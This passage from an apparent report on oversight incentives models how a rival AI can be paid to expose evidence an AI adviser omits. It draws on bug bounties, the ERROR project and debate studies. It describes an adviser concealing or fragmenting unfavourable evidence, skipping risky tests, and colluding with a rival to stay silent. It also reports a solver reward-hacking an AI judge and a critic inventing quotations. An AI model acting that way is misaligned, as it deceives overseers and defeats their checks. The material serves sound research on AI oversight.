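The ruling does not seem to have ended the flooding. In January 2025 the patent office began charging applicants extra once they had listed more than 50 items, which suggests that long lists were still a burden more than 13 years after the ruling. This is weak evidence, because the lists might have been even longer without the ruling. The patent office also kept its own broader definition of materiality for years afterwards. Applicants have another reason to list documents too, since a patent is harder to attack with material that the examiner has already considered. Still, the case suggests that an overseer who raises her threshold should not expect shorter reports if listing an item still has almost no downside and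 leaving it out is still risky.

A threshold also creates the opposite temptation, to split important evidence into pieces that each fall below it. Suppose the adviser puts the load test's failures at three levels of traffic into three separate logs. Each failure alone lowers the overseer's probability from 0.80 to 0.735, a shift of 0.065, which is well below a cutoff of 0.15. Two failures together shift it by 0.142, which still falls short. The rival can counter the splitting by filing the failures as one claim, but only if it finds all three, which together shift the probability by 0.229.

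An AI agent that runs the tests itself has more ways to avoid producing unfavorable evidence than one that only reads the results. It could run several small tests instead of one large one, or never write the summary that would show the pattern. It could also skip a test that it expects the system to fail, which would leave it with no evidence to disclose and the rival with no omission to expose. A heavy penalty for hiding evidence gives the agent more reason to stay ignorant in this way.

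With payment by decision value, the adviser may do best to hide related items together. Suppose the rival finds each hidden item with probability 0.5, independently. If the adviser discloses the complaint and the backup fault and hides only the load test, there is a 50% chance that the rival finds the test and the overseer rejects the plan. If the adviser hides all three, the rival has to find the load test and at least one of the others, and the chance of rejection drops to 37.5%. The rival would also earn nothing for finding only one of them. A separate penalty for each exposed item would discourage this, because the adviser would risk three penalties instead of one.

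Cao and Sun (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, suggest a way to reduce both flooding and fragmenting. A panel would register a fixed list of studies before anyone knows the results and set how prominent each one will be. A study's owner could withhold its result but could not split it into several entries, post it twice or give its space to another study.

In their example, two opposed camps have the same number of observations. One in five observations is a 9 and the rest are 4s, so the true average is 5. If one camp fills its half of the display with 9s and the other uses only 4s, a reader who takes a simple average gets 6.5. When each observation has its own fixed space, the camp that prefers high values can fill only a fifth of its space, while the other can fill four fifths. With a large number of observations, the average of what they show is then 5.

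An overseer could similarly have the adviser register each test before running it and give each one a line in the report. The adviser could not pad the report with unregistered items or divide one test into three. The overseer would also see from a blank line that a test existed, so she would not have to guess whether the adviser had anything to withhold. Registration suits planned tests better than the stray emails and complaints that an agent comes across in the records.

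### AI systems trained or judged with an opponent

Two recent studies of debate show what happens to AI systems when another system criticises their work, although neither tests a bounty for omissions.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether each answer was correct, and its verdicts set the reward. Training with rewards from an AI judge is called RLAIF. The researchers used the true answers only to measure progress.

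In the baseline, the judge saw only a solution. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which read the solution and argued that it was wrong. The judge voted eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest.

Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained remarks that imitated the judge or a critic. The judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the solver still took shortcuts but did not develop the same tricks. Its accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. The stability is probably more useful than the small gain in peak accuracy, since an overseer without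 the true answers would not know when to stop training.

This supports the idea that an opponent can change how the first system behaves. The payment rule resembles a penalty for exposure, since the solver loses whatever the critic wins. In another run, the researchers instructed the solver to give wrong answers. Training with a critic overrode the instruction, and accuracy recovered to a similar peak. Training without a critic also overrode it, but accuracy then declined as the solver learned to fool the judge.

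The critic's behaviour is less encouraging. It learned to point out steps that the solver had skipped, which is the closest the experiment came to exposing an omission. But it also quibbled over the wording of problems, and late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was right. Even when instructed to confirm correct solutions, it learned the same adversarial habits, because only votes against the solver earned it a reward. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic often invented quotations. An overseer who pays only for hard evidence would not pay for an invented quotation, provided she checks it.

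Kenton and colleagues also had to limit the critic to between 50 and 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, it won almost every time by writing at length. Brown-Cohen and Kenton note in a blog post with the same title as the paper that the solver's accuracy collapsed in those runs. They accept that the critic may lie, since they discard it after training and keep only the solver. An overseer who hires a rival to inform a live decision has to rely on what it reports, so she can't accept lies as readily.

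The mathematics problems also differ from advice in that nobody held private information, and the critic could see everything the solver had to work with. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether an opponent would make an adviser disclose a document that the overseer doesn't know exists.

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, studied the judge's side and involved no training. A strong model answered programming or logic problems, and a weaker model judged the answers. In one condition, the strong model only defended its answer. In the other, a second copy of it acted as a critic that could agree or disagree. The study tested five pairs of models and used a score that gives equal weight to the judge's verdicts on correct and incorrect answers.

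The critic raised the score by about 14 to 16 percentage points for three of the pairs and made almost no difference for the other two. Where it helped, the judge improved mostly by accepting fewer wrong answers. Later rounds of rebuttal added nothing, and verdicts with and without them agreed 94–99% of the time. By contrast, Kenton and colleagues found that a rebuttal from the solver helped in training when the judge was weak.

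Pairs of critic and judge succeeded only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In one of the failing pairs, the judge, gpt-oss-20B, did its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts when it heard only the defence, but in 31% when it also heard a critic. In one case, the critic correctly pointed out that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge rejected the objection after drawing up a table of checks that wrongly listed a special rule for zero in the program.

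An original adviser risks little by omitting an item if the overseer dismisses the rival's true claims. In the inspection game, q is the chance that a search ends in an accepted claim, so it depends on both the rival and the overseer. If the overseer wrongly rejects half of the rival's true claims, q falls from 0.5 to 0.25. With a bounty of 10, the adviser then omits the item 40% of the time instead of 20%, and the penalty needed to deter omission at all rises from 10 to 30.

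## Tiers, base fees and combined schedules

Most working programmes combine payment rules, because no single rule does everything the payer needs. The SEC, for example, combines a threshold with a share. A fixed bounty is easy to run but gives advisers no extra reason to look for important evidence. A share of decision value gives them that reason, but doesn't pay for a careful search that finds nothing.

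### Several thresholds in a row

Bug bounties mostly use severity tiers, which are bands of importance, each with its own payment. Tiers are in effect a series of materiality thresholds.

Suppose the overseer has been paying 10 for any claim that changes her probability that the plan is sound by at least 0.15. She now pays 3 for a change of at least 0.05, 6 for at least 0.15 and 10 for at least 0.25. If she measures exactly and judges each item as if the rival had filed it first, the complaint about slow transfers (item a) and the open fault in the backup software (item c) each earn 3, and the failed load test (item b) earns 6. Under the single cutoff, only the load test earned anything.

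In practice she measures with some error. The table uses a standard error of 0.05, as before, and again allows the rival to overstate a shift by 0.03. It also shows the probability that two assessors working separately would set different payments for the same item.

| Item | True shift | Gain from overstating, one cutoff | Gain from overstating, three tiers | Assessors disagree, one cutoff | Assessors disagree, three tiers |
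|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.073 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 11% | 51% |
| c | 0.133 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 47% | 53% |
| b | 0.229 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 11% | 52% |

With one cutoff, only the backup fault lies close to a border, and the ruling on it changes the payment by 10. With three tiers, every item lies within 0.025 of a border, but each ruling changes the payment by only 3 or 4. The overseer then has three small disputes to settle instead of one large one, which is worse if a small dispute takes as long to settle as a large one.

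The lowest tier also makes it profitable again to split a finding into several claims. If the load test failed at three levels of traffic and the rival files each failure separately, each claim moves her by more than 0.05 and earns 3. The total is 9, compared with 6 for filing the whole test as one claim. Under the single cutoff, the separate claims would have earned nothing.

The main advantage of tiers is that the overseer can raise the pay for important evidence without raising it for the rest. At the earlier search costs (1 for the complaint, 12 for the load test and 4 for the backup fault), the rival does best to find the complaint and the backup fault, collect 9, and skip the load test. If the overseer raises only the top payment, from 10 to 13, the rival does best to find all three and file the load test last. The overseer then pays 22 and rejects the plan. The single cutoff cost her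 24 for the same decision, and a fixed bounty would have cost more than 36.

### GitHub's new pay table

On 27 July 2026, GitHub (2026) replaced the pay range at each severity level of its public bug bounty with a fixed sum. It also opened a permanent, invitation-only VIP programme that pays more to researchers who have already found enough bugs. The old ranges below come from The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). All sums are in US dollars.

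| Severity | Old range | New public payment | VIP payment | Findings needed for VIP entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 617–2,000 | 250 | 1,000 | 7 |
| Medium | 4,000–10,000 | 2,000 | 7,500 | 4 |
| High | 10,000–20,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 | 2 |
| Critical | 20,000–30,000+ | 10,000 | 30,000+ | 1 |

GitHub says it dropped the ranges because they left researchers uncertain and made work for its staff. A range lets the two sides argue over the amount even when they agree on the tier. GitHub can still add a bonus for exceptional work, so it has kept some discretion.

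The larger reason was a growing queue. In Help Net Security's *GitHub revamps bug bounty program with new VIP tier, payout changes* (2026), Jarom Brown, who works on the bounty, describes a sharp rise in reports that show no real security impact, including theoretical attacks that fail when examined. Researchers without a good enough record on HackerOne can now submit up to four reports while they build that record.

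The new public table hardly changes relative pay. As at the bottom of the old ranges, a critical flaw earns twice as much as a high one and five times as much as a medium one. The stronger incentive to look for serious flaws now comes from the VIP programme, but entry to it depends on a much flatter scale. A critical flaw pays as much as 40 low ones, yet someone can qualify with just seven low ones, which pay 1,750 dollars in total. This fits badly with GitHub's stated aim of rewarding better reports over more reports.

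VIP entry can also reward researchers for holding back flaws. A researcher with two critical flaws would earn 20,000 dollars by filing both in the public programme. If she files one, waits for her invitation and then files the other, she earns at least 40,000 dollars. She risks somebody else reporting the second flaw first, and according to The Hacker News, GitHub hasn't said whether qualifying guarantees an invitation. An overseer who paid proven rivals at a higher rate would create the same incentive to wait.

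GitHub doesn't seem to have published any results since July. Even if junk reports have fallen, it would be hard to say why, because GitHub introduced the lower pay, the VIP programme and the limit on submissions at the same time.

Software can do some of the sorting. Elastic (2026), another software company, received over 1,390 bug reports in the first half of 2026, more than in the previous two years combined. It built an AI agent to triage them and calibrated it against 3,300 real reports. The agent matched human triage decisions 85% of the time, though assigning a severity tier is probably harder. An overseer could let a similar system handle the clear cases and decide the borderline ones herself.

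### Paying scientists to find errors

The University of Bern's *ERROR* project, which began in February 2024, is closer to the overseer's problem because it pays people to check somebody else's written conclusions against the underlying data. It selects influential papers, mostly in psychology, asks the authors for permission, and hires a reviewer to look for mistakes in the data, code and text.

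Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors* describes a project that pays a reviewer up to 1,000 Swiss francs for checking a paper, whatever the result, plus a bonus of up to 2,500 francs that rises with the severity of the errors. The paper's authors get 250 francs for answering questions and sharing their data, and another 250 if the reviewer finds only minor errors or none. The project rules on severity, so neither the reviewer nor the authors decide what the reviewer is owed.

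The programme has moved slowly. By August 2024, only 17 of 134 selected papers had their authors' agreement to a review. Few authors answered the emails, and some no longer had the data. Reviewers were also hard to find, because they need technical skill and no ties to the authors. The people who fit are often PhD students or junior researchers, who could damage their careers by criticising senior ones. In *The ERROR project*, a July 2025 letter to the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, the psychologist Malte Elson, who leads the programme, reported that four of about 100 reviews planned over four years were complete. One had found a major error that affected a core conclusion. *ERЯOR*, a 2026 talk by Elson, Hussey and colleagues, still describes pay that rises with the severity of the errors found and a payment to authors whose work proves reliable.

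Most of these difficulties don't carry over to AI advisers. An AI rival has no career to protect, and the original adviser can't refuse the check if the overseer holds the records. The rival isn't motivated by money either, so "payment" means a reward in training or a fee to the company that runs it. In training, a base fee that the model receives whatever it does has no effect, because adding the same amount to every outcome leaves the best action unchanged. The fee affects behavior only if the model has to search to get it. A company, however, may need an unconditional fee before it will take the job.

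So ERROR provides little evidence of how strongly an AI rival would respond to a bonus. Four reviews would be too few to show that even for people. ERROR is more useful for identifying arrangements that an overseer would also need, such as access to the underlying data and an independent ruling on severity.

To prevent collusion, the organisers don't let authors nominate their own papers or choose their reviewers. Elson adds that planting an error makes little sense when the paper must first become influential, which can take years, and the prize is a few thousand francs. The defence against collusion is weaker for AI, because an adviser could leave something out and a cooperating rival could collect the bounty the same day.

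Ruben Arslan, who runs ERROR with Elson and Ian Hussey, has also offered a bounty on his own papers. His *Bug Bounty Program* sets tiers by what a coding error changes. An error that changes a number in the paper but no conclusion earns 50 euros, one that changes a conclusion earns 200, and one that changes the main conclusion in the abstract earns 400. These tiers are helpful because two people can usually agree on which one applies. He offers only a beer for pointing out a missing citation, partly because its importance is hard to agree on and a larger reward would invite haggling.

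An overseer could define her tiers in the same way. The lowest might cover any relevant omission, the next an omission that contradicts a statement in the report, and the highest a set of claims that reverses her provisional decision. She would have fewer arguments over whether a shift was 0.14 or 0.16. But the top tier would be a decision test with a large jump in payment, so a rival would have good reason to exaggerate evidence that fell just short of changing her mind.

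### A base payment and a tiered bonus

ERROR combines a base fee with a tiered bonus, so a search that finds nothing still earns something. Suppose a search costs the rival 3 and finds something worth a bonus one time in four. With no base fee, the bonus has to be 12 for the rival to break even. With a base fee of 2, paid only for a real search, a bonus of 4 is enough. The overseer pays 3 on average either way, but the smaller bonus cuts the gain from exaggerating by two thirds.

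The saving disappears if she can't tell a real search from a pretended one. A rival that does nothing still collects the base payment unless she notices. Write d for the chance that she does and withholds the 2. Searching beats idling only if

2 + 0.25 × bonus − 3 ≥ 2 × (1 − d)

so the bonus must be at least (3 − 2d) / 0.25. That is 4 if she always catches an idle rival, 8 if she catches it half the time, and 12 if she never does. In the last case the base payment achieves nothing except to raise her average bill from 3 to 5.

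A log of opened files helps, but a rival can open files without reading them carefully. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (2024) proposes planting artificial bugs to make bug bounties more effective, and planted omissions could similarly test a rival's effort. Without faking any evidence, the overseer could delete two disclosed items from the rival's copy of the original adviser's report and see whether the rival reports them missing. If a real search finds each item 80% of the time, independently, and she withholds the base payment only when the rival misses both, she would wrongly penalise 4% of real searches. The deleted items should be about as hard to find as the omissions she cares about, or the rival will learn to do a quick search that catches only the easy ones.

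### A small bounty and an occasional large bonus

An overseer who can properly value only a few plans could pay a small fixed bounty for every accepted claim and add a value-based bonus on a random sample of plans. Suppose she pays 2 per claim. After the rival has filed, she selects one plan in 20 at random, values all the claims about that plan together, and pays a bonus of 20 times half their decision value. On average, the bonus gives the rival half the decision value of its claims.

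At the earlier search costs, the rival earns the most by finding all three items. It expects 6 in small bounties and 19.2 from the bonus, for a profit of about 8. If it stopped at the complaint and the backup fault, it would lose 1. The combination therefore corrects the main weakness of a fixed bounty, which is that the rival neglects important evidence that is expensive to find. The overseer also expects to pay 25.2 instead of 39.

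Most of the time, though, the rival spends 17 and receives 6. If she selects the plan, it receives about 385 more. A small company might refuse such terms, and a developer using them as a training reward would need many cases to get a clear signal. Payment errors also grow. If the overseer misjudges her final belief by 0.05, the bonus on a selected plan changes by 100.

A bonus that never falls below zero needs no deposit, unlike the corrections to quick estimates described earlier. But a rival who hides the passed repeat of the load test loses nothing if the overseer finds out. The small bounties also still slightly reward splitting claims and reporting trivia. The overseer could limit this by paying for only a few claims per plan, much as Arslan lets each person claim at most five.

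### A capped share of decision value

A cap protects the overseer's budget and removes some reasons to game a share. Suppose the rival earns half the decision value, up to 10 per plan. The load test and the backup fault are worth 20 together, so they already earn the maximum. Adding the complaint, which wouldn't change the decision, used to raise the rival's pay to 19.2 but now adds nothing. The rival also gains nothing by using alarming language to lower the overseer's belief from 0.40 to 0.30.

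The cap also makes waiting less attractive. For the rival described earlier, which holds the complaint and the load test and might find the backup fault next week, the cap cuts the expected pay for waiting from 11.1 to about 6.5. That rival will now file at once if it thinks the chance of another rival filing first is above 55%, instead of 73%.

But a cap of 10 would deter the rival from searching if finding the load test and the backup fault costs 16. The cap has to exceed the cost of the most expensive search the overseer wants done, and a cap of 18 would save her very little. A cap therefore suits an AI rival that can search cheaply better than it suits a human investigator. She should also raise the cap with the stakes, because a plan ten times as large would otherwise earn the rival the same 10, although a more expensive search would be well worth paying for. And the cap has to apply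 to the plan as a whole, because a rival with two accounts could otherwise collect the full 19.2.

### Paying the original adviser for a clean record

All of these designs pay the rival, but the original adviser loses nothing by hiding evidence. An overseer who can't fine the adviser could pay it a bonus when a real search finds no omissions, as ERROR does for authors.

An adviser that hides evidence loses the bonus only if the rival finds the evidence, so the bonus has to be as large as the penalties worked out earlier, from just over 1.1 when the rival succeeds nine times in ten to 40 when it succeeds one time in five. The overseer pays the bonus every time the adviser behaves well, whereas a penalty that works costs her nothing. A bonus of 40 would cost more than the 38.5 she saves by rejecting the plan. In training the difference hardly matters, since rewards cost the developer nothing.

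A search that finds nothing doesn't prove that the adviser hid nothing. If the adviser hides something in one case out of five and the rival finds it half the time, one clean result in nine is false. If the rival finds it nine times in ten, about one in 40 is false. ERROR's first completed review found only minor errors in a paper by Jan Wessel, yet a simulation Wessel ran put the chance of at least one remaining error in his data at 96%, according to Nature. Planted omissions would help here too, because the overseer could hold back the bonus whenever the rival missed them.

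The bonus also makes the rival's silence more valuable. If the bonus is 10 and the adviser has already hidden something, the rival's silence is worth 20 to the adviser, 10 from the approval and 10 from the bonus. If the bounty is below 20, the adviser could pay the rival more than the bounty to stay quiet and still come out ahead. A penalty of the same size would create the same incentive.

The overseer then has to decide what counts as a clean record. If any omission forfeits the bonus, the adviser again has a reason to bury the load test in a long list. ERROR avoids this by letting authors keep the bonus after minor errors, but payments then depend on whether an error is classed as minor or major. The overseer could pay the bonus only if the adviser ran every test it had registered, so that it couldn't keep its record clean by skipping risky tests.
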